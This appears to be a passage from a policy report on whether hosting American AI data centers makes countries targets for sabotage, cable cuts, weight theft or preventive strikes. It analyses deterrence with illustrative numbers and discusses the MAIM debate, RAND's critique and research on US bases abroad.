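Interceptors and reinforced roofs cannot stop an intruder with a stolen password or a ship that drags its anchor across an internet cable. Such attacks usually do less damage than missiles, but they also happen in countries at peace. The Associated Press has tracked more than 210 incidents across Europe since February 2022 that Western officials link to Russia (Dazio and Burrows, 2026, *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia*).

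### Why threats deter covert attacks less well

Analysts call hostile acts short of war "gray-zone tactics." In *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray-Zone Tactics Against Taiwan*, Hsu (2026) explains that each act usually changes little, so governments have little motive to deter it, but the acts can add up to a large change.

It is also hard to prove who carried out an attack. According to Gondola's *Kibertámadások és szabotázsakciók sorozata érte Európát* (2026), the technology industry group DigitalEurope counted 16 serious incidents, including 11 cyberattacks, in Europe between October 18 and November 18, 2026. Only three of the incidents had a publicly identified culprit. Gekker and colleagues write that the US government can usually work out who carried out a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to prove this in public.

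For covert attacks, q, the chance that the patron responds, therefore has two parts:

q = a × r

where

- a is the chance that the patron can show who was responsible, soon enough and convincingly enough to act,
- r is the chance that it then responds.

When an attacker announces a missile strike, a is close to one. The next example uses invented numbers to compare two attacks on Host B, an open one and a covert one a tenth as large. In both cases p is 0.5 and q is 0.34, which is just high enough to deter the open attack. R is also a tenth as large for the covert attack, because governments usually try to respond in proportion.

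| | B | S | a | r | R | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open missile attack | 60 | 3 | 1 | 0.34 | 80 | 30 | 30.2 | No, barely |
| Covert attack, culprit usually unclear | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 8 | 3 | 1.1 | Yes, by 1.9 |
| Covert attack, culprit always clear | 6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.34 | 8 | 3 | 3.02 | No, barely |
| Culprit always clear, patron seldom responds | 6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 8 | 3 | 1.1 | Yes, by 1.9 |

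The adversary would gain as much from ten covert attacks with an unclear culprit as from the missile attack, but would lose about 11 instead of 30. Better identification of culprits would solve the problem only if the patron were willing to act on small incidents, and it often isn't. Few adversaries would believe a threat to retaliate for every burned cable, but if the patron threatens to retaliate only for large attacks, they are free to carry out small ones.

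Emily Harding proposes treating attacks on critical American companies as attacks on the United States, but her proposal doesn't settle whether a theft of files or a small fire counts as an attack. Gekker and colleagues suggest economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties, set out in a detailed classified policy and a shorter public statement. They warn that publicly naming AI assets as strategic could show adversaries how valuable and vulnerable those assets are.

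### Who cut the Red Sea cables

In 2024, damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea disrupted roughly a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. The Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, were suspected of cutting the cables but denied it. American officials thought the most likely cause was the anchor of the Rubymar, a cargo ship that drifted after a Houthi missile hit it and the crew abandoned it.

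If the officials were right, the Houthis caused the damage without necessarily intending it. Suppose investigators thought there was a 30 percent chance that the Houthis cut the cables deliberately, a 60 percent chance that the drifting ship caused the damage and a 10 percent chance of an unrelated accident. There would then be a 90 percent chance that the Houthis caused the damage, but only a 30 percent chance that they meant to. If there were an even chance that Iran, which arms the Houthis, had ordered any deliberate cut, the probability that Iran ordered the damage would be only 15 percent. On this evidence, a government could reasonably blame the Houthis but would not have a good case for punishing Iran.

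The United States was already bombing the Houthis for attacking ships, so a separate punishment for the cables would have been hard to distinguish from the existing bombing. The same was true after Iran's attacks on Amazon.

Cutting a cable leaves a data center intact but can disconnect it from distant customers. A Gulf site that runs models for users in South Asia could lose much of its business, while a training run on the same campus might continue. A cut also spreads the damage over many countries, so each has less reason to respond than the victim of a direct attack would.

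### Cables around Taiwan and in the Baltic

Taiwan has had more success catching suspects. On February 25, 2025, the *Hongtai 58*, a ship with a Chinese crew, dropped its anchor and severed a cable between Taiwan and its Penghu Islands. Taiwan's coast guard seized the ship, and in June a court sentenced the captain to three years in prison. That January, another ship with a Chinese crew turned off its tracking system before cutting a cable that connects Taiwan to the United States.

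Hsu cites Taiwan's intelligence chief, who said that each of the island's cables was damaged slightly more than 0.5 times a year on average from 2019 to 2023, compared with a global average of 0.2. He blamed most of this on deliberate acts by ships with Chinese flags or crews. The high rate alone doesn't prove intent, since the waters around Taiwan are busy with fishing boats and cargo ships that can damage cables by accident. Even when a court can prove intent, jailing a captain does Beijing very little harm.

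European governments have relied more on patrols. After suspected sabotage of cables in the Baltic Sea, NATO launched an operation called Baltic Sentry in 2025 to protect them. Hsu finds no comparable American effort around Taiwan and proposes one with Japan and the Philippines.

Hsu also recommends that Taiwan set up backup satellite links and develop its own capacity to repair cables, because it now relies heavily on repair ships based in other countries. These measures reduce B, the adversary's gain from a successful attack, even if nobody identifies the attacker. They matter most against the attack Hsu fears, in which an adversary cuts most of Taiwan's cables at once. Such an attack could put as much pressure on the island as an invasion.

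### Fires at power lines and satellite stations

On January 3, 2026, arsonists burned a bridge carrying power cables in southwest Berlin. The fire cut electricity to 74 care homes, about 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). A temporary repair took until January 7, making the power cut the city's longest since 1945. DW reports that the attack also disrupted trains and caused widespread internet outages.

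The far-left group Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility for the attack, and German federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. Computer Weekly reports that the group cited AI's "insatiable" demand for energy. A large data center would normally have generators to get through the first hours of such an attack, but most of its neighbors would not. People in the host country could therefore suffer more than the company whose electricity use the attackers resented.

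A second group of fires is a better test of how the US government responds when someone covertly attacks an American company on an ally's soil. On September 23, 2026, a fire south of Warsaw damaged a ground station for SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink. The fire destroyed the distribution panel that connects to the station's antennas, according to Meduza's *Starlink ground station catches fire near Warsaw* (2026). The Insider's *Polish officials suspect sabotage after fire at Starlink station* (2026) reports that the station provided internet to Ukraine's armed forces. Poland's minister for the intelligence services said he had "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was responsible.

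By mid-October a fire had damaged another Starlink station, in Bulgaria. On October 18, intruders tried to burn Starlink equipment at a company in Vilnius, Lithuania. The company had nine antennas that Ukraine used. It had been warned of possible threats, and its employees put out the fire before it disrupted service, according to Daily Baltic's *Police identify two suspects in attempted Starlink arson in Vilnius* (2026).

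The response has been police work. German police arrested two Turkish citizens over the Polish fire, and Turkish police made 85 more arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* (2026). Lithuanian police believe the same two men carried out the attacks in Lithuania and Bulgaria and were connected to the arsonists in Poland, according to The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries* (2026). In November, Poland, Germany, Lithuania and Bulgaria planned a joint investigation, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Four EU countries plan joint investigation into Starlink arson attacks* (2026).

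The United States is not publicly known to have retaliated for the fires. Poland has an alliance treaty with the United States, which the Gulf states lack, and its government publicly blamed Russia. If an attack on an American company's equipment brought no visible retaliation under those conditions, a small fire at a data center in a country without a treaty is unlikely to bring any.

### Stealing a model without damaging the site

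Many of the most valuable things in an AI data center are files, including model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. Gekker and colleagues note that in 2024 the US government made protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority". But the government has never said what would happen to a country that stole a model's weights.

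Their evidence of the danger consists of intelligence assessments and expert testimony, not a confirmed theft of model weights. Other AI secrets have been stolen. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI supercomputers. The US responded by prosecuting him, which punishes an employee far more than any government that might have benefited.

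In the incidents that DigitalEurope counted, intruders sought money or disruption instead. They stole about €100 million from a French bank through one of its suppliers. They also reset supermarket freezers in several countries, some to 50°C, so stores had to throw away large amounts of food.

Hosting compute can make theft of model weights more likely by adding sites where a company stores them. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of a successful theft each year, a company with ten sites would face a 9.6 percent chance of at least one. Staff are another weakness. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked government-supported background checks for sensitive jobs at AI companies tenth in cost-effectiveness, but the US government would find it harder to vet local hires at sites abroad.

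An adversary that is secretly copying files from a data center has a reason not to bomb it, because it needs the site to keep running. This raises S, the inequality's term for the adversary's own loss from an attack. But a patron that fears theft may keep its best models at home, which would leave the host with less valuable work and the patron with less reason to defend the host.

### Whether compute brings more sabotage

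Russian sabotage in Europe appears to depend much more on the war in Ukraine than on who owns the computing. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, found that sabotage linked to Russian intelligence rose 16 percent in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks doubled to 14. Confirmed attacks on military industry made up 28 percent of incidents, transport 22 percent and energy 7 percent. The IISS expects Germany and Poland to remain the main targets because their factories and transport links help supply Ukraine.

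Changes over time support the same conclusion. Germany had about 28 incidents in the five months from November 2024 and about five in August and September 2026, although companies had continued to build data centers there. Both periods were peaks of Russian activity, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the trend.

The Starlink fires also fit this explanation. American ownership may have made the stations more attractive, but Poland has many American businesses, and the arsonists chose one that Ukraine's army relied on. Commercial AI data centers might draw similar attacks if Ukraine's army relied on them too. Otherwise, they would probably affect which buildings Russian agents considered attacking more than how often the agents attacked.

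New targets could still lead to some more attacks, because saboteurs are easier to replace than Iran's drones were. Russia recruits many of them online, often criminals or vulnerable people with no training, and can find more. Activists are a separate danger. Volcano Group's statement shows that AI can give extremists a reason to attack the grid. But the group had already claimed an attack on the power supply of Tesla's factory near Berlin in 2024, so AI may have changed its justification more than its plans. An American threat against a foreign government would not deter such a group.

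Counts of Russian sabotage and other hybrid activity vary so much that researchers are unlikely to detect a few extra attacks caused by data centers. A researcher cited by Small Wars Journal (2025) counted only four acts of Russian sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, while the IISS counted 55 incidents of Russian hybrid activity between November 2024 and March 2025. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

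### Help from American companies and intelligence agencies

Hosting compute may also help protect a country from covert attacks. Ukraine shows how useful American companies can be. According to Harding's essay for CSIS, Microsoft engineers have worked closely with Ukrainians to defend against cyberattacks since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Cisco has helped secure critical infrastructure. SpaceX supplied Starlink to replace damaged internet connections. Ukraine also moved data to cloud sites inside and outside the country, and Harding believes this helped give it an edge in the war. The engineers lowered p, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the copies abroad lowered B.

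But Ukraine got this help without hosting a cloud region owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. American companies and the US government wanted to help a country under attack, and they could do much of the work remotely. Ukraine's experience is therefore much stronger evidence for the value of close ties with hyperscalers than for the value of hosting their data centers.

The help can also stop. In October 2026, Ukraine suddenly lost some of its access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which limited its ability to intercept Russian strikes, according to PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026). Musk blamed President Trump and the US military (Parks, *Musk blames Trump and US military for Ukraine's Starshield restrictions*, 2026), but people familiar with the matter told CBS News that the decision was Musk's own (*Musk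 chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). Either way, Ukraine had little control over a service it needed to defend itself. The episode also weakens Hsu's suggestion that Taiwan use Starlink as a backup for its cables, although Hsu recognizes that Musk's business interests in China could cause a conflict of interest.

A hyperscaler with a data center in the host country has a stronger reason to stay involved because it has property to protect. But its security team will protect the company's servers first and may do nothing for the local power grid. The patron's intelligence agencies may not make up for this. Harding reports that even American companies with security-cleared staff find the government's information thin, inconsistent or late. The failed arson in Vilnius shows why better warnings are worth having.

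Whether the host gains overall depends on how much of the country the company protects. Suppose a country faces 100 attempted intrusions a year and 10 percent succeed. If hosting American compute raises the number of attempts to 120, but the company's security team halves the success rate on the targets it protects, the country will suffer fewer successful intrusions only if the team protects more than a third of the targets. A host could achieve this by moving its ministries, hospitals and banks to the company's cloud, but they would then all depend on the same foreign company.

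## Striking data centers to stop a rival's AI program

Russian sabotage in Europe appears to be mostly about the war in Ukraine, but a government could also attack a data center because it fears the AI a rival is developing there. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that great powers would sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, or threaten to. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

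### From fear to sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with sole control of such a system could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would never use this power against them. If it lost control of the system, its rivals and allies would be in danger anyway.

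The most dangerous stage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A small lead could then become overwhelming. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

Sabotage also looks feasible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A frightened government could start by covertly interfering with a training run and, if that failed, bomb data centers. A government that expected this would hesitate to race for superintelligence.

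Under the silicon shield, the patron threatens the adversary to protect a data center, whereas under MAIM the adversary threatens the data center to restrain the patron. The adversary's gain from a successful attack, B, can also be far larger than in the earlier examples, because the adversary may believe its survival is at stake. If B is 1,000 and the chance of success, p, is only 0.1, the expected gain is 100. With S at 3 and R at 80, as for Host B, the expected loss is 83 even if the adversary is certain that the patron will respond, so only a threat of much worse punishment could deter the attack.

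Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but MAIM relies on prevention. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to show why the difference matters. In its model of a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where

- I is the up-front cost,
- π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate,
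- D is the damage from retaliation.

If I is 10, π is 0.1 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed 9,100. In the model, the race to artificial general intelligence has no such minimum, because the winner dominates the loser too completely for the loser to retaliate. A rival that accepts this reasoning has to act before the race is over.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the standoff safer by telling each other which actions would provoke sabotage, trying mild sabotage before severe sabotage, and allowing some inspection of data centers. They also advise building AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war. But an attacker that expects a milder response has less reason to hold back. The first phase of the UAE's campus is close to an air base that American troops use, so an attack there could easily look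 like the start of a larger attack.

### Why a host might be easier to hit

The debate about MAIM mainly concerns the United States and China attacking each other. Extending it to countries that host American data centers is an inference, but several of the two powers' reasons for restraint toward each other apply less to an attack on a host country.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either country in an AI race would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it faced a rival's decisive advantage. Most host countries have no nuclear weapons, and the Gulf states have no treaty that obliges the United States to defend them.

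There is also a technical reason China might strike data centers in a host country rather than in the United States. China apparently cannot launch long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Washington would know was non-nuclear, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI) and deterrence by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Missiles flying toward a host country might cause alarm, but they wouldn't look like an attack on American cities.

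The next example uses invented numbers to compare the same work in two places. In both, p is 0.5, S is 3, and B counts only what the rival gains by slowing the patron's AI.

| | B | q | R | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training in the patron's homeland | 100 | 0.90 | 200 | 50 | 183 | No, short by 133 |
| Frontier training at Host B | 100 | 0.25 | 80 | 50 | 23 | Yes, by 27 |
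| Chatbots for local users at Host B | 10 | 0.25 | 80 | 5 | 23 | No, short by 18 |

Washington would probably care more about a frontier cluster at Host B than about an ordinary data center there. But the chance that Washington responds (q) would have to reach about 0.59 to deter the attack.

Host B would then be in danger because of a patron's AI program that it can't slow or negotiate limits on. A rival that wants to warn Washington may prefer to do so by attacking Host B, and it may not aim at the data center itself. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how a country could hold back an adversary's AI by attacking its supply of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. The model is preliminary and does not estimate how well such attacks would work. In a host country, much of that electricity and water would come from systems that the public also uses.

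The inference has weaknesses. An attack on a data center abroad would warn the United States, which could then protect its remaining sites before China struck again. The United States might also treat the attack as the start of a campaign against its whole AI program and respond as strongly as it would to an attack at home. And China could instead slow American AI by stopping production at Taiwan's chip factories.

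### Which premise each objection attacks

Delaney breaks MAIM into three premises and estimates how likely each is, assuming the ones before it are true. In the example, China sabotages the United States, though Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to do so because it can't compete in AI.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% | Progress is hard to observe, and nuclear weapons may still deter a superintelligent rival |
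| China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | About 60% | Red lines are vague, and China fears escalation |
| The United States backs down | About 60% | Training can continue elsewhere, and Washington may think China is bluffing |

Delaney multiplies the three estimates to get about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. Whether Washington backs down may matter less to a host country, because its data center could be destroyed either way. The first two estimates alone imply a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage. That figure is one researcher's judgment and covers American AI in general, not specifically sites abroad. It also includes cyberattacks and hired saboteurs, which Delaney considers much more likely than missile strikes.

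**Progress is hard to observe.** China will fear a rival's AI program only if it can see the danger coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centers could mislead both sides, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built relatively cheaply. A government could also make the opposite mistake and see a race to superintelligence when a rival is only stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

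Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI projects, and that poor visibility into those projects would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want inspections to reduce the uncertainty. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a policy, but until those inspections exist, a host's data center could still be bombed by mistake.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage. They argue that the American and Chinese programs were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion, in which AI improves AI, could turn a lead of months into one that the rival could not close.

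**Red lines are vague.** China may never decide to act if no event clearly marks the point at which AI becomes intolerable. Delaney suggests that the United States could add computing capacity in steps too small for any one of them to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as a red line, but they distinguish it from research in which AI merely assists people. That distinction may be hard to apply, because Rendall and colleagues think AI has arguably already begun to speed up its own development.

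Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. If talks fail, they write, a country can use early sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line. This argument makes the host's problem worse, because a foreign data center is a plausible target for such a warning. Damaging it would get Washington's attention at less risk than an attack on American soil.

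**Training can be spread or moved.** Delaney argues against the premise that Washington would back down, because the United States might keep developing AI in underground data centers or by linking several sites for one training run. This possibility also weakens the premise that sabotage could cause a six-month delay. Hendrycks and Khoja don't directly address distributed training, but they say that protecting AI projects against sabotage would take time and effort and make the projects less competitive.

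A simple calculation shows how much an attacker would have to destroy. It measures an attack by the delay it causes, as does the model of missile strikes in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*. If the patron's total compute doubles every nine months, roughly the recent pace, losing a share s of it sets the patron back by

9 × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) months

| Share of compute destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|
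| 2% | 8 days |
| 10% | 6 weeks |
| 25% | 3.7 months |
| 37% | 6 months |
| 50% | 9 months |

The first gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi would equal between 1.6 and 3.5 percent of the compute in the United States when it opens, so losing it would set American AI back by only one or two weeks. This estimate assumes that all compute is equally useful and that new capacity keeps arriving on schedule. A rival trying to stop American AI would gain little by attacking a single host country, unless the site held the only cluster large enough for an important training run, in which case the delay would be much longer.

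**A strike may lead to escalation.** Fear of a wider war could keep China from striking, but if it did strike, anger could keep the United States from backing down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger comes from the race, and that an agreed sequence of measures, from mild to harsh, would reduce it. But this depends on the victim recognizing a limited attack as limited. Delaney notes that attacks on AI data centers in the United States would seem less outlandish if war had already broken out over Taiwan. The same would be true of attacks on host countries.

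### RAND's critique and its alternative

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, have made the most thorough case against MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the critique he wrote with two colleagues. He argues that the threat lacks credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that each would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

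The number of targets matters much less to a country with only one or two large American sites. A rival could disable those sites with ordinary weapons, even though that wouldn't stop the American program. The critique therefore gives more reason to think MAIM would fail than to think hosts would be safe.

RAND's researchers also argued that the threat of attack might not deter anyone, because a country loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could still help by forcing the country to spend money on protection and by steering it away from the riskiest methods. If, as is likely, an Emirati company owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, the United States would have even less reason to hold back from a strike there, since others would pay for much of the damage.

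Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gains total control. He also reports that Chinese experts don't see a decisive defeat approaching. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that they improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make their societies more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient AI industry, so that an adversary has less reason to start a conflict over it.

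Making American compute more resilient could help host countries if it spreads the compute so widely that no single site is worth attacking. But if the United States and a rival promised only not to attack data centers on each other's territory, hosts would be at greater risk, because American sites abroad would be the only ones the rival could attack without breaking the promise.

### How the hosted work changes the risk

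Brookings says the security risk of a data center abroad depends on its location, its owner, the host country and its workloads. A rival that wants to slow American AI would probably care most about the workloads.

| Work at the site | Why a rival might want to stop it | How easily the patron could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | It produces the next leading model | Hard during a run, unless another cluster is large enough |
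| AI systems doing AI research | They could speed up every later model | Easier, because much of it consists of smaller jobs |
| Serving local users | It hardly affects the patron's lead | Usually easy, if data laws allow it |

Automated AI research deserves as much attention as training. In the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear, a huge number of AI systems would run experiments and write code, and most of that work is inference. A country that banned frontier training but allowed this research could still be hosting the activity a rival feared most.

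The rival also has to guess what a site is doing, since the same chips can do all three kinds of work. In the earlier example, attacking Host B was worth 100 to the rival if the site trained frontier models and 10 if it ran chatbots. If the rival believes there is more than a 40 percent chance of frontier training, it will consider an attack worthwhile, even if the site actually runs only chatbots. Inspections could lower that suspicion, but AI Frontiers doubts that either country could reliably tell consumer services from dangerous projects in time.

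Little is publicly known about what large data centers abroad run. Most frontier work is probably still done in the United States, because the rest of the West has so little large-scale compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon and Anthropic use. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

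The large Gulf campuses are mostly plans, and there is no public evidence that an American lab has trained a frontier model at one, though a lab could once a campus is large enough. A host that agrees to a cloud site today may therefore face a different risk in a few years without making a new decision, unless its contract limits what the operator can run.

### Why the Gulf strikes do not test MAIM

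Iran attacked Amazon's data centers to punish American companies and back up its demands, as the Modern War Institute essay explains, not to stop the United States from developing superintelligence. Iran was also already at war, so its decision is weak evidence of whether a country at peace would start a war over AI.

Clancy and Naugle cite the March strikes as a sign that data centers become strategic targets once AI becomes an instrument of national power. The strikes are good evidence that cheap drones can disable a data center for months, which supports MAIM's premise that sabotage is feasible, but they provide no evidence that fear of a rival's AI would lead a government to attack.

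Hendrycks and Khoja offer a closer comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear program, where the motive was prevention, as it would be in MAIM. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison fits an attack on a host country better than one on the United States or China.

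## How the risk differs between host countries

A foreign data center adds little to the danger in South Korea, because North Korean artillery can already reach Seoul. Malaysia has no enemy likely to bomb it, so a foreign data center there could become one of the few reasons for an attack.

### Treaty allies, Gulf partners and non-aligned hosts

Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Nordic countries have defense treaties with the United States, and American forces use bases in most of them. The Gulf states have American bases but no mutual defense treaty, and Malaysia and India have neither.

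| Host | Main adversary and its reach | American guarantee | Air defense | Large foreign site or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | China and North Korea, whose missiles cover the whole country | 1960 treaty | Patriot batteries and missile-defense destroyers | Amazon's cloud regions in Tokyo and Osaka, operating |
| South Korea | North Korea, whose missiles cover the whole country | 1953 treaty | Patriot, THAAD and Korean systems | Amazon and SK's 100-megawatt site in Ulsan, planned to open from 2027 |
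| United Kingdom | Russia, with long-range missiles and saboteurs | NATO | Little on land against ballistic missiles | Microsoft and Nscale's site in Loughton, announced in 2025 |
| Norway | Russia, which has large bases close to the border | NATO | Mostly medium-range systems | A 230-megawatt site near Narvik, announced in 2025 |
| Australia | China, though most of its missiles can't reach the big cities | 1951 treaty | Little on land against ballistic missiles | Microsoft and Amazon expansions, planned to 2029 |
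| UAE | Iran, a short drone flight away | No treaty | Stopped about 95 percent of Iran's drones | Stargate UAE, first two buildings complete |
| Malaysia | None likely, though China is the strongest power nearby | None | Short-range only | Microsoft's cloud region near Kuala Lumpur, opened in 2025 |
| India | Pakistan and China, both with missiles in range | None, but India has nuclear weapons | Russian S-400s and Indian systems | Google's $15 billion campus in Visakhapatnam, announced in 2025 |

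An enemy's ability to strike a host country can matter as much as the country's security guarantees. Australia publicly supported the American campaign against Iran, as The Nightly reported, and Iran could not have hit Sydney in return. But on the first night of the war, an Iranian drone hit Al Minhad, an air base near Dubai that Australian forces use, according to JNS's *Australian personnel ‘safe’ after Dubai base hit in Iranian drone strike*.

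The Strategist's *Predictability as power* (2026) argues that remoteness from conflict gives Australia an advantage over Israel and the UAE in attracting data centers. Microsoft plans to invest A$25 billion in Australia by the end of 2029, and Amazon plans to invest A$20 billion between 2025 and 2029. But Amazon announced its plan nine months before the Iranian drone strikes in the Gulf, so the strikes can't explain its decision.

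The next example uses the inequality to check, for each of the three groups, whether an attack in peacetime would be worthwhile for the attacker. The numbers are invented, and p is still 0.5 and R is still 80. The data center adds 20 to B in each country.

| | B | S | q | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ally, without data center | 60 | 5 | 0.80 | 30 | 69 | No, short by 39 |
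| Treaty ally, with data center | 80 | 5 | 0.80 | 40 | 69 | No, short by 29 |
| Gulf partner, without data center | 60 | 2 | 0.40 | 30 | 34 | No, short by 4 |
| Gulf partner, with data center | 80 | 2 | 0.45 | 40 | 38 | Yes, by 2 |
| Non-aligned host, without data center | 10 | 6 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | No, short by 5 |
| Non-aligned host, with data center | 30 | 10 | 0.10 | 15 | 18 | No, short by 3 |

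The treaty ally loses the most safety margin because the United States had already promised to defend it, so hosting the data center hardly affects q, the probability that the United States would do so. The ally can withstand that loss, but the Gulf partner can't because its margin was small to begin with.

The non-aligned host stays safe in this example only because the adversary's own companies rent chips there, as Chinese companies do in Southeast Asia. If those companies left before a war, S would fall back to 6 and the adversary would have a net gain of 1 from attacking. Malaysia's main defense agreement, with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, only requires the members to consult one another if Malaysia is attacked. India is in a stronger position because it can retaliate by itself. Visakhapatnam is also the headquarters of the Indian navy's eastern fleet, so an enemy would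 have reason to attack the city even without Google's campus.

### Whether American bases draw attacks on their hosts

Large foreign AI sites are too new for statistical research, but researchers have studied American troops abroad for decades. *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, a RAND study by O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues, compared troop locations since the Second World War with records of wars and smaller disputes. Countries with American troops nearby had fewer wars on average, but more low-level incidents such as threats and displays of force. Where the United States stationed many troops inside a country, its potential adversaries also started more serious disputes, though still short of war.

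*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) separated U.S. forces abroad by type and added case studies of Berlin in 1961 and Iraq in 1994. Heavy ground forces, such as tanks, showed the clearest deterrent effect, especially when they were near the threatened country but not on the front line. There was little evidence that air or naval forces deterred anyone. Light ground forces inside the host country were associated with more disputes, but that result depends heavily on data from Japan.

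These are correlations, and the United States tends to send troops where it expects trouble. Frederick and colleagues tried to allow for this by first modeling where American troops go, but no such correction is complete. The Cato Institute, which favors fewer American bases, accepts RAND's finding that troops in Korea may have prevented war but also led to many provocations. It adds that North Korea, Russia and China have other reasons not to invade their neighbors.

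*Protection or Provocation*, a doctoral dissertation, studied countries that admitted their first American base or closed their last one, and found no relationship between bases and terrorist attacks in most of them. But *Transnational Terrorism as an Unintended Consequence of a Military Footprint* found support for the idea that stationing troops abroad provokes terrorism against the country that sent them. Both results could be true if terrorists mainly attack the foreign power's people and property, wherever these are. An American data center is such property, although neither study included data centers.

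The RAND results on both disputes and deterrence apply poorly to data centers. Frederick and colleagues suspect that many of the extra disputes arise when rival forces probe each other at close quarters, which doesn't happen with data centers. The deterrent effect seems to come from the ability to fight, which data centers also lack. Iraqi records, for example, suggest that Saddam Hussein's government especially feared American ground troops because they could overthrow it.

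Sending troops during a crisis may protect a host more. About two thirds of the international crises Frederick and colleagues studied escalated to major clashes or war, but little more than a quarter did when the United States sent forces. But there were only about two dozen such deployments, and the United States may have chosen crises it thought it could contain. Shows of force seem to help less. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* found that short naval missions and bomber flights had no statistically significant effect.

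### Pine Gap and the decision to accept being a target

Australians have argued for more than 60 years about whether American facilities make their country a target. The argument now centers on Pine Gap, a joint American and Australian intelligence base near Alice Springs. The base receives signals from spy satellites and gives early warning of missile launches.

Gough Whitlam, then deputy leader of the opposition Labor Party, said in 1963 that an enemy would target any foreign base in Australia. He demanded "no annihilation without representation", as Declassified Australia's *THE MYTH OF A ‘JOINT’ PINE GAP* (2026) recalls. In 1973, when Whitlam was prime minister, the United States put a base in Australia on alert during the Arab-Israeli war without telling him. Declassified Australia says the base was Pine Gap, but Kim Beazley, a later defence minister, says in The Strategist's *ANZUS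 at 70* (2021) that it was the naval communications station at North West Cape.

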